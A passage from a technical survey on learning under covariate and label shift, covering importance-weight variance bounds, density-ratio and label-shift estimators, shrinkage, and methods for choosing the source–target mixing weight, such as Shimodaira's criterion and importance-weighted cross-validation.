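The largest weight, M, appears only in the term that shrinks like 1/m, so with enough data the second moment matters more. The hospital weights have M = 28.5. For a single model, 10,000 NIH images and τ = 0.05, the two added terms come to about 0.084, compared with about 0.025 for 10,000 labelled target images. For the NIH images, a simpler bound that uses only M would give 0.39.

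The second moment also appears in a lower bound, so the dependence on it is not just a product of the proof. If the class contains a model that is always wrong, and m is large enough relative to M²/Var_S(w), then the largest gap between estimated and true risk is at least √((E_S[w²] − 1)/(4m)) with probability above a small positive constant.

For weights with no upper limit but a finite second moment, Cortes and colleagues prove that

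R_T(f) ≤ weighted average loss + 2^(5/4) √(E_S[w²]) × [(v log(2em/v) + log(4/τ)) / m]^(3/8)

where v is the pseudo-dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued functions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the added term takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times for a bound that shrinks like 1/√m. The numbers are large. For Gaussian inputs with δ = 1, v = 10 and τ = 0.05, the added term is 0.67 with 10,000 examples and 0.14 with a million. The power of 3/8 comes from a simplification, and Cortes and colleagues have a more complicated version with a faster rate.

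Both bounds can be written in terms of Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence of order k is log(E_S[w^k])/(k−1). At order 2 it is the logarithm of the second moment of the weights, and as k grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest weight. Maia Polo and Vicente show that if the second moment is finite, the effective sample size divided by m converges to exp(−D₂), where D₂ is the order-2 divergence. The square root of the second moment in the bound above is therefore one over the square root of this limit.

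If the second moment is infinite, this theorem gives no guarantee. Cortes and colleagues tested both the finite and infinite cases with linear classifiers in the plane, using a mixture of two Gaussians for the source and another for the target. When the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the limit of √½ ≈ 0.71, the error fell fairly quickly with more data. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied widely over the 40 runs. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) proves bounds that need only a finite moment of some order above 1, so a guarantee is still possible when the second moment is infinite.

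### How softer weights reduce the variance

Cortes and colleagues also extend their analysis to any positive weights u in place of w. The error then has a bias part, |E_S[(w − u)ℓ]|, and a sampling part that grows with E_S[u²]. All three interpolations from the earlier sections accept some bias to reduce the sampling part. Truncation, which replaces every weight above a cap c with c, does the same.

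- Mixing the risks gives the multiplier 1−α+αw, which has a second moment of 1 + α²(E_S[w²] − 1). At α = 0.5 this removes three-quarters of the excess over 1. In the hospital example it takes the second moment from 10.2 to 3.3, so 1,000 images are worth about 303 instead of 98. If the second moment of w is infinite, it stays infinite at every α above 0.
- Flattening has a second moment of E_S[w^(2γ)]. For γ up to ½ this is never above 1, whatever the distributions, so flattening can make an infinite second moment finite. It still doesn't limit the largest weight unless w already has a limit.
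- Relative weights never exceed 1/η, where η is the target's share of the denominator, as Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, emphasise. Their second moment is at most 1/η too.
- Truncation limits both the largest weight and the second moment to c.

The table below shows how reweighting affects 1,000 source examples when inputs are Gaussian and δ = 2. The second column is the average input in the population that the weighted data represent, which is 0 for the source and 2 for the target.

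| Weights | Average input | Effective sample size | Limit on the largest weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | 2 | 18 | None |
| Mixed risks, α = 0.5 | 1 | 69 | None |
| Flattening, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 368 | None |
| Relative weights, η = 0.5 | 1 | 450 | 2 |
| Truncation, c = 10 | 1.56 | 154 | 10 |

The three interpolations move the average input equally far, but mixing leaves far fewer effective examples than the other two because it keeps half of the target's weight even at inputs where the source has very little data. Giving those inputs less weight also has a drawback if the model is misspecified, as in the straight-line example.

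The cap of 10 in the table reduces the weights of only 1.6% of source examples, but the inputs it affects make up 44% of the target. With this cap, the estimated risk for a loss between 0 and 1 can be too low by as much as 0.28 on average. In the experiment with a ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues found that capping the weights made no difference until it affected the largest 1%, and then it only increased the error. Grouping the weights into quantiles and giving every example its group's average weight led to faster learning than using the full weights. They expect capping to be more useful when the large weights result from estimation errors.

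Theoretical results for truncation are more favorable if the cap depends on the sample size. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that kernel ridge regression with truncated weights reaches the best possible worst-case rate. In the bounds in *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm For Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2025), raising the cap reduces the bias but increases the variance. More data reduce the variance but not the bias from a fixed cap, so the cap should rise as the sample grows.

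Kouw, Krijthe and Loog reduce the variance without softening the weights. They subtract β(w_i − 1) from each weighted loss, which leaves its expected value unchanged because the weights average exactly 1 over the source. If ρ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses, the best β multiplies the variance by 1−ρ². Estimating β from the same data adds a small bias, of order 1/m. In simulations with 50 source examples per data set, they used the corrected estimate to choose the strength of regularisation. On average, the correction made almost no difference. In the 10% of data sets with the most variable weights, the ordinary estimate led to much worse choices and the corrected one did not. The correction can affect which model looks best only if β differs between models, because a single β would change every model's estimate by the same amount.

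### Two labelled samples

With n labelled target examples, the mixed objective needs no importance weights, but a large α can still make it noisy. For a fixed model whose loss has the same variance V in both distributions, the mixed average has variance

V × [α²/n + (1−α)²/m]

Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives α/n = (1−α)/m. The left side is the weight of one target example and the right side is the weight of one source example, so the variance is lowest when every example counts equally. This happens at α = n/(n+m), where the bracket equals 1/(n+m). At any other α, the bracket is larger by

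(α − n/(n+m))² × (1/n + 1/m)

One over the bracket is the effective sample size of the combined data. In the spam-filter case from Ben-David and colleagues, with 10,000 source messages and 100 from the new user, it changes like this:

| α | Weight of a target message relative to a source message | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0099 (pooling) | 1 | 10,100 |
| 0.1 | 11 | about 5,500 |
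| 0.5 | 100 | about 396 |
| 1 | Source messages not used | 100 |

Raising α from its pooling value to 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by nearly half, and raising it to 0.5 reduces it by 96%. At α = 0.5, the effective sample is still almost four times as large as the new user's messages alone would provide. If their mail is harder to classify, so that its losses vary more, the α that minimizes variance is smaller than the pooling value.

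## What changes when the weights have to be estimated?

The calculations so far treated the importance weights as known. In practice one has only an estimate ŵ, and its errors change the objective itself. For a fixed model f with losses of zero or more, the reweighted source risk differs from the target risk by

|E_S[ŵℓ] − R_T(f)| = |E_S[(ŵ − w)ℓ]| ≤ E_S|ŵ − w| × (largest loss)

If the estimated weights still average 1 over the source, the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, so the gap is at most half this bound. More labelled source examples don't remove the bias unless they also improve ŵ.

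Suppose the two hospitals differ only by label shift, and someone estimates Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate as 30% instead of 34.2%. The weight on an NIH pneumonia image falls from 28.5 to 25, and the weight on any other NIH image rises from 0.67 to 0.71. The average absolute error in the weights is only 0.084, because the large error affects 1.2% of the images. For a loss between 0 and 1, the objective is then wrong by at most 0.042 for any model, so the model that minimises it has an excess target risk of at most 0.084.

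In the mixed objective, the multiplier 1−α+αŵ scales the weight error by α, so a smaller α limits the damage from bad weights.

### Density ratios for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, one can estimate the weights w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) from unlabelled inputs. The obvious method is to estimate each density and divide. Chow (2022) explains in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* that this works poorly in high dimensions without strong assumptions about the form of the densities. Most methods estimate the ratio directly instead.

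One of them turns the problem into classification:

1. Pool m source inputs with u unlabelled target inputs, and label each input by where it came from.
2. Train a classifier that outputs c(x), the probability that an input came from the target.
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds c(x)/(1−c(x)) estimate u p_T(x) / [m p_S(x)].
4. Multiply the odds by m/u to get ŵ(x).

With 9,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, an input with c = 0.25 has odds of 1/3 and a weight of 9 × 1/3 = 3. The classifier needs accurate probabilities, which is harder than correctly guessing whether an input came from the source or the target. With equal sample sizes, c = 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and c = 0.99 gives 99, so an error of 0.01 in the probability can double the weight.

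Kernel mean matching, which needs no classifier, chooses a weight for each source example so that weighted averages of many features over the source match the plain averages over the target. If the features were x and x², this would match the mean and the variance. A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, lets the method match infinitely many features at once. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the only solution is the true density ratio. The method uses a matrix with a row and a column for every example, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Lipton and colleagues could run a label-shift version on at most about 8,000 examples.

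KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure), published by Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues in 2008, writes ŵ(x) as a sum of bumps centred on target inputs, with nonnegative coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that maximize the average of log ŵ over the target inputs while keeping the average of ŵ over the source inputs at 1. With plenty of data, this makes ŵ(x)p_S(x) as close to the target density, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the bumps allow. Because ŵ is a function, it also gives weights for new inputs, whereas basic kernel mean matching gives weights only for the source examples it used.

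### Why high dimension makes this hard

A density ratio has to describe every difference between the two input distributions, even in variables unrelated to the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, derive bounds on how much estimating this ratio adds to excess target risk. The added term shrinks like N^(−s/(2s+p)), where N is the number of inputs used for the estimate, p is the number of input variables and s measures how smooth the logarithm of the ratio is. With s = 2, halving this term takes about 23 times as much data if p = 5, and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much if p = 100.

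They address this by estimating the weights in a smaller space. First, a network learns a representation with d variables from the labelled source data. A domain classifier then estimates the density ratio between the source and target inputs in this representation, and a final model trains on the representation with those weights. If the representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label, d replaces p in the exponent. The weights also vary less, because each one is the average of the original weights over all source inputs with the same representation. In the earlier example of fifty independent inputs whose means each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the weights had a second moment of about 90. If only one of these inputs affects the label and the representation keeps only that input, the second moment falls to about 1.09.

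But a learned representation, like any selection of inputs, can also drop relevant information and turn covariate shift into posterior drift. Weights can't remove the resulting bias. Suppose a representation keeps the result of a blood test but drops the patient's age. At some test result, 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients have the disease. If 80% of source patients and 20% of target patients with this result are younger, the probability of disease given the representation is 16% in the source and 34% in the target. A weight that depends only on the test result leaves the 16% unchanged. The general bound of Jiao and colleagues includes separate terms for the lost information and for this difference between source and target. In their experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest mean target accuracy of four variants, so the losses didn't outweigh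 the gains there.

A second difficulty is that the true ratio may have no upper limit, while standard kernel methods can only produce bounded functions. Liu and colleagues solve this with a detour. They estimate the relative weight r(x), which is bounded, with a target share of η in its denominator. They then cap the estimate and convert it back with

ŵ(x) = (1−η) r(x) / [1 − η r(x)]

The cap is necessary because, near the upper limit of 1/η, a small change in the relative weight produces a large change in the ordinary weight. With η = 0.5, relative weights of 1.93 and 1.98 correspond to ordinary weights of about 28 and 99. Liu and colleagues let the cap rise with the sample size and prove near-optimal convergence rates for the final regression. The proof requires the weights to have a finite moment of some order above 2, the relative weight to be smooth, and the number of unlabelled inputs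 to grow fast enough with the number of labelled ones.

### The doubly robust correction

Another approach accepts that ŵ will be inaccurate and adds a second estimate to compensate. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, study it for squared error. One first fits a pilot model g to predict the label from the input, then chooses the final model f to minimise

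(1/m) Σ_source ŵ(x_i) [(y_i − f(x_i))² − (g(x_i) − f(x_i))²] + (1/u) Σ_target (g(x_j) − f(x_j))²

The last sum uses the pilot's predictions in place of target labels, and the first sum uses real source labels to correct the pilot's mistakes. If the weights are right, the two terms with g cancel on average and leave the ordinary reweighted risk. If the pilot is right, the expected value of the square bracket at each input is the label noise, which doesn't depend on f, so wrong weights don't change which f is best.

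When both are wrong, the part of the error that depends on f is

−2 E_S[(ŵ − w)(f* − g) f]

where f*(x) is the true average label at x. The two errors multiply, so either one being small is enough. Lee and Ma prove that the excess target risk is at most 4 times the root-mean-square error of the weights times the root-mean-square error of the pilot, plus terms for finite samples. With errors of 0.5 and 0.1, the product term is 0.2, and halving both errors reduces it to 0.05. In well-specified parametric models, they show that the excess risk can shrink as fast as 1/n, where n here stands for the sample size.

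These guarantees assume that the model class contains f*. Under that assumption, an unweighted fit also converges to the best model for the target, so the guarantees don't cover misspecified models, where weights are most needed.

### Black-box estimation for label shift

Label shift is easier because there is only one weight per class. The target labels are missing, but any classifier's predictions on the target contain information about them. Lipton and colleagues use this in black-box shift estimation:

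1. Train a classifier on one part of the source data.
2. On the rest, estimate the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the source probability that the classifier predicts class i and the true class is j.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled target inputs and record q_i, the share that it assigns to class i.
4. Solve the linear system Cw = q for the weights.

The last step works because label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged. The classifier therefore assigns the same fraction of class j examples to class i in both populations, so q_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j.

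Take a source in which 10% of patients are ill, and a classifier that flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The joint probabilities are:

| | Truly ill | Truly healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Suppose the classifier flags 38% of target patients. Then

0.08 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.38

0.02 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.62

and the solution is w₁ = 4 for ill patients and w₀ = 0.67 for healthy ones. The target rate of illness is 4 × 10% = 40%.

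The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as C is invertible, but a weak classifier makes the estimate very noisy. In this example the estimated rate of illness is (q₁ − 0.1)/0.7, where 0.7 is the gap between the flagging rates for ill and healthy patients. With 100 target patients, sampling error in q₁ gives the estimated rate a standard error of about 0.07. If the classifier flagged 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the gap would be 0.1 and the standard error about 0.50. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting the confusion matrix can also amplify errors in the matrix itself.

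With more classes, the smallest singular value σ of C takes the place of this gap. It is zero if C isn't invertible, and Lipton and colleagues' error bound grows like 1/σ. Their algorithm sets every weight to 1 if σ is below a threshold. It also replaces negative weights with zero, because a negative weight would make training maximise the loss on that class. Negative weights can easily occur by chance. For example, if the classifier flagged 8% of target patients, the formula would give a rate of −3%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the method's weights improved faster with more data than those from kernel mean matching. The method did worse than the baseline on extremely small datasets, partly because it splits the source data in two.

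For a continuous label such as blood pressure, the weight has to be estimated as a function of the label. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, do this by solving an integral equation in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. If there is enough data to estimate the weights, the final regression reaches the best possible convergence rate for standard kernel regression; otherwise, the error in the weights dominates.

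### Maximum likelihood and calibration

Black-box estimation in its simplest form uses only the predicted class and throws away the classifier's confidence. The maximum-likelihood method of Saerens and colleagues keeps it. It starts with the source class frequencies, uses Bayes' rule to adjust the classifier's probabilities for each target input, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get new class frequencies. It repeats the last two steps until the frequencies stop changing. This amounts to choosing the weights that maximise the average over target inputs of

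log Σ_y w_y p̂_S(y|x)

where p̂_S(y|x) is the classifier's estimate of the source probability. The objective is concave, so the search can't get stuck at a merely local maximum.

The method treats these probabilities as correct, so it can fail if the classifier is overconfident. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that its estimates converge to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. A classifier is calibrated here if, among all source inputs that receive the same class probabilities, the classes occur with exactly those frequencies.

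They illustrate the need for calibration with two equally common source classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and variance 1. The classifier uses only the sign of x and assigns every prediction the same confidence. With μ = 1 it is right 84.1% of the time, so its confidence should be 84.1%. If its confidence is 95% instead, and the first class makes up 80% of the target, the estimate of that share converges to about 73% as the target sample grows. Black-box estimation with the same classifier would converge to the correct 80%, because it measures the error rate on labelled source data.

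Calibrating the classifier on held-out source data reverses the comparison. In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues found that maximum likelihood with calibration had 2 to 10 times lower mean squared error than black-box estimation, depending on the size of the shift. When they gave maximum likelihood only the information in the confusion matrix, it did about as well as black-box estimation. They conclude that the advantage comes from using the classifier's probabilities, which are finer than the confusion matrix, and has little to do with the likelihood objective.

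Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method that relies less on calibration. It first estimates class frequencies from the classifier's most confident predictions, then works through the remaining examples from most to least confident, updating the frequencies after each one. Only the top class after each adjustment has to be right. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method was consistently more accurate than maximum likelihood.

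### Shrinking the weights toward 1

With few target examples, even a good method can give worse weights than no correction at all. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues therefore estimate the shift θ = w − 1 and shrink it twice. The first shrinkage adds a penalty on the length of θ to the linear system, so that a nearly singular confusion matrix no longer produces enormous weights. The second multiplies the estimate by a number between 0 and 1 before training. This number is the target weight α, because

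1 + αθ̂ = (1−α) × 1 + α(1 + θ̂)

is the multiplier of the mixed objective.

For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with high probability

excess target risk ≤ sampling error + (1−α)‖θ‖ + αε

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the true shift and ε bounds the error of its estimate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ε is

(1/σ) × [(‖θ‖ + 1)/√m₀ + 1/√u]

with m₀ the number of source examples set aside for the confusion matrix. The bound is very loose. In the example with weights of 4 and 0.67, ‖θ‖ is about 3, so at α = 0 it allows an excess risk of 3 for a loss that can't exceed 1. The average absolute difference between the true weights and 1 is only 0.6, because the rare class has the large weight.

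Once the sampling term is fixed, the bound is linear in α, so it is lowest at α = 0 (no weighting) or α = 1 (full weighting). In the experiments, however, intermediate values did better. On MNIST, with 1,000 source images and five classes that each made up 1% of the source, an intermediate α gave the highest accuracy with 10 to 500 target images. No weighting was best with very few target images, and full weighting was best above 1,000. Full weighting became best with fewer target images when the classifier used for the confusion matrix was better.

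A likely reason is that the bound adds up worst cases, while the typical error of the weights favours a compromise. If θ̂ is correct on average and has total variance v, the expected squared error of the shrunken weights is (1−α)²‖θ‖² + α²v, which is lowest at

α = ‖θ‖² / (‖θ‖² + v)

In the two-class example, this gives α ≈ 0.65 with 10 target patients and 0.95 with 100, counting only sampling error on the target. These values give the most accurate weights, but not necessarily the most accurate classifier.

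Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 20% over the baselines when the shift is large and there is plenty of target data. They also warn that in some cases the unweighted classifier beat every weighted one.

### Confidence regions for label weights

One can also report how uncertain the weights are. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, start with a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted class frequency. Instead of inverting the matrix, they keep every set of nonnegative weights that is consistent with all the intervals:

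C_high w ≥ q_low and C_low w ≤ q_high

These constraints are linear, so a standard optimisation method can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. In the two-class example, suppose each entry of C is known to within 0.01 and each predicted frequency to within 0.05. The weight for ill patients, estimated as 4, could then be anywhere from about 2.8 to 5.6.

If the starting intervals jointly hold with 95% probability, the region contains the true weights with at least 95% probability at any sample size. Li and colleagues prove that its intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method that carried intervals through the matrix inversion. They also show that treating estimated weights as exact can make prediction sets unreliable. In a simulation with 100 source and 100 target examples, sets built this way to contain the true label 90% of the time did so at a rate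 well below 90%.

### Synthetic examples for a rare class

When the target is a hypothetical population with balanced classes, the target frequencies are known, but people often rebalance the data with new examples instead of weights. They then have to estimate what the rare class looks like. Xia and Klusowski prove that the excess risk on the balanced target is at most, up to a constant,

(error from training on truly balanced data) + (cost of transfer)

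The cost of transfer depends on the distance between the distribution that generates the synthetic examples and the true distribution of the rare class.

The simplest generator copies existing examples at random, which on average is the same as giving the rare class a larger weight. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new points between a rare example and its near neighbours. If the rare class lies on a ring, these points fall inside the ring, and the error grows with the distance between neighbours. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours tend to be far apart. The bound for SMOTE therefore has every term in the bound for copying plus one of order N₁^(−1/d), where N₁ is the number of rare examples and d is the number of input variables. With 1,000 rare examples, this extra term is about 0.03 for d = 2, 0.50 for d = 10 and 0.87 for d = 50, ignoring constants.

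A larger upper bound doesn't prove that SMOTE does worse on any given dataset, but Xia and Klusowski report experiments that agree with the theory. They advise against SMOTE unless the dimension is low enough for the extra term to be negligible.

### When label shift holds only approximately

All the label-shift estimators assume that each class looks the same in both populations. Suppose that in the two-class example the new hospital's scanner raises the share of healthy patients who get flagged from 10% to 15%. If 40% of target patients are ill, the classifier flags 41% and the estimated share of ill patients is 44%, which is fairly close. But if only 10% are ill, as in the source, the estimate is 16%, and reweighting corrects for a change in class frequencies that didn't happen. Solving the linear system doesn't reveal the error in either case, because both estimates are valid class frequencies.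 Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by checking whether the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues extend their bound to violations of label shift by adding 2(1+α)D, where D is the average of |1 − p_S(x|y)/p_T(x|y)| over the target. This term doubles as α goes from 0 to 1, so such violations are another reason to be cautious about full weighting.

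Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested how much such violations matter in practice. They took 14 image, text and tabular datasets whose classes look somewhat different in source and target, such as tumour slides from different hospitals. They varied the target's class frequencies to create 560 pairs of source and target, and trained more than 30,000 models. Most of the models used domain-adaptation methods, which learn from unlabelled target data as well as labelled source data. These methods often beat a model trained only on the source when class frequencies changed little, but nearly all of them did worse than that model when the frequencies changed severely.

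A two-step correction repaired most of the damage. During training, it balanced the classes in both the source and target data, using the model's predicted labels for the target data. After training, it estimated the target class frequencies with the methods above and adjusted the classifier's outputs to match. The correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when class frequencies stayed the same. However, adjusting the outputs slightly hurt three methods on images when the shift was small or absent, as the scanner example would suggest.

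The estimators are thus useful even when their assumption is somewhat wrong, at least when class frequencies change a lot. But this evidence mainly supports adjusting a trained classifier's outputs. Two methods in the benchmark used importance weights during training. They improved on their unweighted versions, but under severe shifts they often did worse than the model trained only on the source.

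## How should the mixing parameter be chosen?

Lowering α adds bias and raising it adds variance. A small example lets us compare the two in the same units. Suppose the input X is 0 or 1, the label Y is X plus noise of variance 4, and the model predicts the same constant for every input, under squared-error loss. X = 1 has probability 0.2 in the source and 0.8 in the target, so the importance weights are 4 for X = 1 and 0.25 for X = 0. There are 50 labelled source examples and no target labels.

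The best constant for the target is 0.8. With unlimited data, the mixed objective gives 0.2 + 0.6α, which is too low by 0.6(1−α). With 50 examples, the noise also gives the fitted constant a variance of 4(1+2.25α²)/50, because the multipliers 1−α+αw have a second moment of 1+2.25α². The excess target risk of a constant is its squared distance from 0.8, so on average it is

0.36(1−α)² + 4(1+2.25α²)/50

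plus a misfit term below 0.01 that comes from variation in X. The excess is 0.44 at α = 0 and 0.26 at α = 1. It is lowest, at 0.20, when α = 2/3.

For m source examples, the best value is α = m/(m+25), which is about 0.29 for 10 examples and 0.95 for 500. If Y didn't depend on X, the model would be well-specified and α = 0 would be best at every sample size. The calculation requires the sizes of the bias and noise, which nobody knows in advance. Practical rules estimate or bound them, and the choice of rule depends mainly on whether any target examples have labels.

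### With labelled target data

Ben-David and colleagues choose α by minimising their bound on excess target risk. Let C stand for the complexity of the model class and A for the total divergence, which is d/2 + λ plus an allowance for sampling error. Without constants and logarithms, half of the bound is

√C × √(α²/n + (1−α)²/m) + (1−α)A

The first term is the sampling error of the mixed average, and the second bounds its bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives

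√C × [α/n − (1−α)/m] / √(α²/n + (1−α)²/m) = A

Squaring both sides and solving for α, with D² = C/A², gives

α = n/(n+m) × [1 + m/√(D²(n+m) − nm)]

if n is below D², and α = 1 otherwise. If A = 0, then D² is infinite and the formula reduces to pooling.

Ben-David and colleagues describe two phase transitions in this formula, one of which happens at n = D². Starting from α = 1, moving a small amount ε of weight to the source lowers the sampling term by about ε√(C/n) and raises the bias term by εA. The source is therefore worth using only if √(C/n) exceeds A, however many source examples there are. For their product reviews, with C = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that, the bound is lowest with no weight on the source. The change can be abrupt. With a million source examples, the best α is about 0.25 at 3,000 target examples and 1 at 3,132.

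The other transition concerns small sources. Ben-David and colleagues write that with few target examples, a source that is too small should also be ignored. Their formula gives a gradual change, however, as these values for 1,000 target examples show:

| Source examples | α under pooling | α that minimises the bound | Weight of a target example relative to a source example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
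| 100 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8.4 |

A source with 100 examples gets a total weight of only 4%, but each of its examples still counts nearly half as much as a target example.

Ben-David and colleagues also tested the formula on the reviews by training classifiers with different values of α, again with clothing reviews as the target. Blitzer and colleagues give the details in the earlier version of the paper. With 2,500 source and 1,000 target reviews, the estimated distances were 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.780 for books. The formula gives α ≈ 0.39, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.56 for these, compared with 0.29 for pooling. Test error was roughly convex in α, and the value that minimised the bound also gave a low test error in every case. Intermediate values did better than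 using only the source, only the target, or pooling, and the best α increased with more target data.

This supports the shape of the bound but not its numerical values, for which Ben-David and colleagues had far too little data. They left out λ and the sampling error of the divergence, and they replaced the theorem's complexity term with a much smaller one. With the theorem's constants and the same A, the threshold would be hundreds of thousands of target examples instead of 3,130. Blitzer and colleagues used one complexity constant for all their curves, because choosing a separate one for each curve would have let them put every minimum where they wanted it.

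The sharp cut-off at D² comes from a bias term that is linear in 1−α. In the two-value example the bias enters as a square, which is flat at α = 1, so moving a little weight to the source always helps. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) finds the same for large samples in a model with one parameter, when the source and target values of the parameter are close. The best weight for a source example, relative to a target example, is

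1/(1+tm)

where t is the squared difference between the two parameter values times the information that one example carries about the parameter. This never reaches zero. The whole source is then worth m/(1+tm) target examples, which is always less than 1/t. If t = 1/500, for example, 10,000 source examples are worth about 476 target examples.

People can also choose α without the theory by holding out some target labels, training with several values, and keeping the model with the lowest held-out error. This works for any loss and any kind of shift, but it needs a fair number of labels. Suppose two spam filters disagree on 10% of the new user's messages. With 50 held-out messages, the measured difference between their error rates has a standard error of up to 4.5 percentage points, so a real difference of 3 points is easy to miss.

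*Mixed-Sample SGD* (2025) notes that the best weight is usually not known in advance, and turns the choice into a constraint. It looks for the model with the lowest source risk among those with a low enough risk on the labelled target sample. The resulting guarantees are near-optimal if sample risks are reliable estimates of the true ones.

With many sources, each source has its own weight. Deng, Kuzborskij and Mahdavi (2023), in *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation*, choose the weights by minimising an estimated bound with two terms. The first is the weighted sum of the gaps between each source's loss and the target's loss, taken at the model where that sum is largest. The second is a sampling term that grows when the weight falls on small samples. If the gaps were fixed, their simplified objective would give each source a weight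 proportional to its sample size times how far its gap is below a common cut-off, and sources with gaps above the cut-off would get no weight. But the gaps depend on a search over models, which for neural networks can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Their algorithm is therefore only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement.

### Shimodaira's information criterion

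If only source examples have labels, the reweighted average loss on those examples can estimate the target risk, but the estimate is too optimistic for a model fitted to the same examples. It also can't be used directly to choose α, because the fully weighted fit minimises this average and would always score best.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira corrects for this with a penalty. Let v be the weights used in training, which could be 1−α+αw or w^γ. The criterion is

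−2 Σ w_i log p(y_i|x_i) + 2 tr(JH⁻¹)

where p comes from the model trained with v. The sum uses the full weights w whatever v is, because it has to estimate target risk. H is the average second derivative of the v-weighted loss with respect to the parameters, and J is the source average of w v s sᵀ, where s is the gradient of the log-likelihood. The trace measures how much the same noise affects both the fit and its score. With a well-specified model and no shift, it equals the number of parameters, and the criterion becomes Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a standard tool for choosing between models.

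In the two-value example, the penalty is 8(1+2.25α)/50 in units of squared error, so it rises from 0.16 at α = 0 to 0.52 at α = 1. Let Δ be the fully weighted estimate minus the unweighted one. Leaving out terms that don't depend on α, the criterion is approximately

(1−α)²Δ² + 0.36α

and it is lowest at α = 1 − 0.18/Δ², or at 0 if that is negative. The average of Δ² is 0.54, which would give the correct value of 2/3. But Δ itself has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so the chosen α varies widely. It is 0 in about a third of data sets and above 0.8 in about a fifth.

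This variation adds to the error. The table gives average excess target risks for the example, assuming normally distributed noise with known variance and using large-sample approximations. In the last column, Y is just noise that doesn't depend on X.

| Choice of α | Y = X plus noise | Y is only noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no weighting) | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Chosen by the criterion | 0.29 | 0.14 |
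| Best fixed value | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The criterion does slightly worse here than always using full weights when weighting is needed, but much better when it isn't. Someone who doesn't know which case applies may reasonably accept this trade-off, but can't expect to match the best fixed value's 0.20 with 50 examples.

*Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference* (2021) extends the approach to Bayesian models and uses it to choose the flattening exponent. Kimura and Hino suggest using an information criterion or Bayesian optimisation to search over both the share of the target and the type of mean in their family of weights. A larger search can find better weights, but it also raises the chance that a candidate scores best because of noise.

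### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation avoids the optimism by scoring each model on examples that it wasn't trained on. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, adapt it to covariate shift:

1. Split the labelled source examples into k parts.
2. For each candidate value of γ (or α), train on all parts but one, using the weights for that value.
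3. Average the losses on the remaining part, using the full importance weights.
4. Repeat for every part and choose the value with the lowest average score.

A held-out example is independent of the model it is used to score, so the importance-weighting identity applies. If each part contains a single example, the expected score exactly equals the expected target risk of a model trained on m−1 examples. The proof holds for any loss, model or training method, so the approach also works for classification error, which has no useful derivatives. With class weights in place of input weights, it works for label shift too.

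In a regression test, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve. The source inputs were N(1, 0.5²) and the target inputs were N(2, 0.25²). Over 1,000 runs, the mean squared test error was 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose γ and 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation did. The best γ in hindsight gave 0.069, of which about 0.063 was noise. Ordinary cross-validation does badly because it estimates source risk and so tends to select little or no weighting. In a classification test, the error rates were 10.8% with weighted cross-validation, 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% with the best γ in hindsight.

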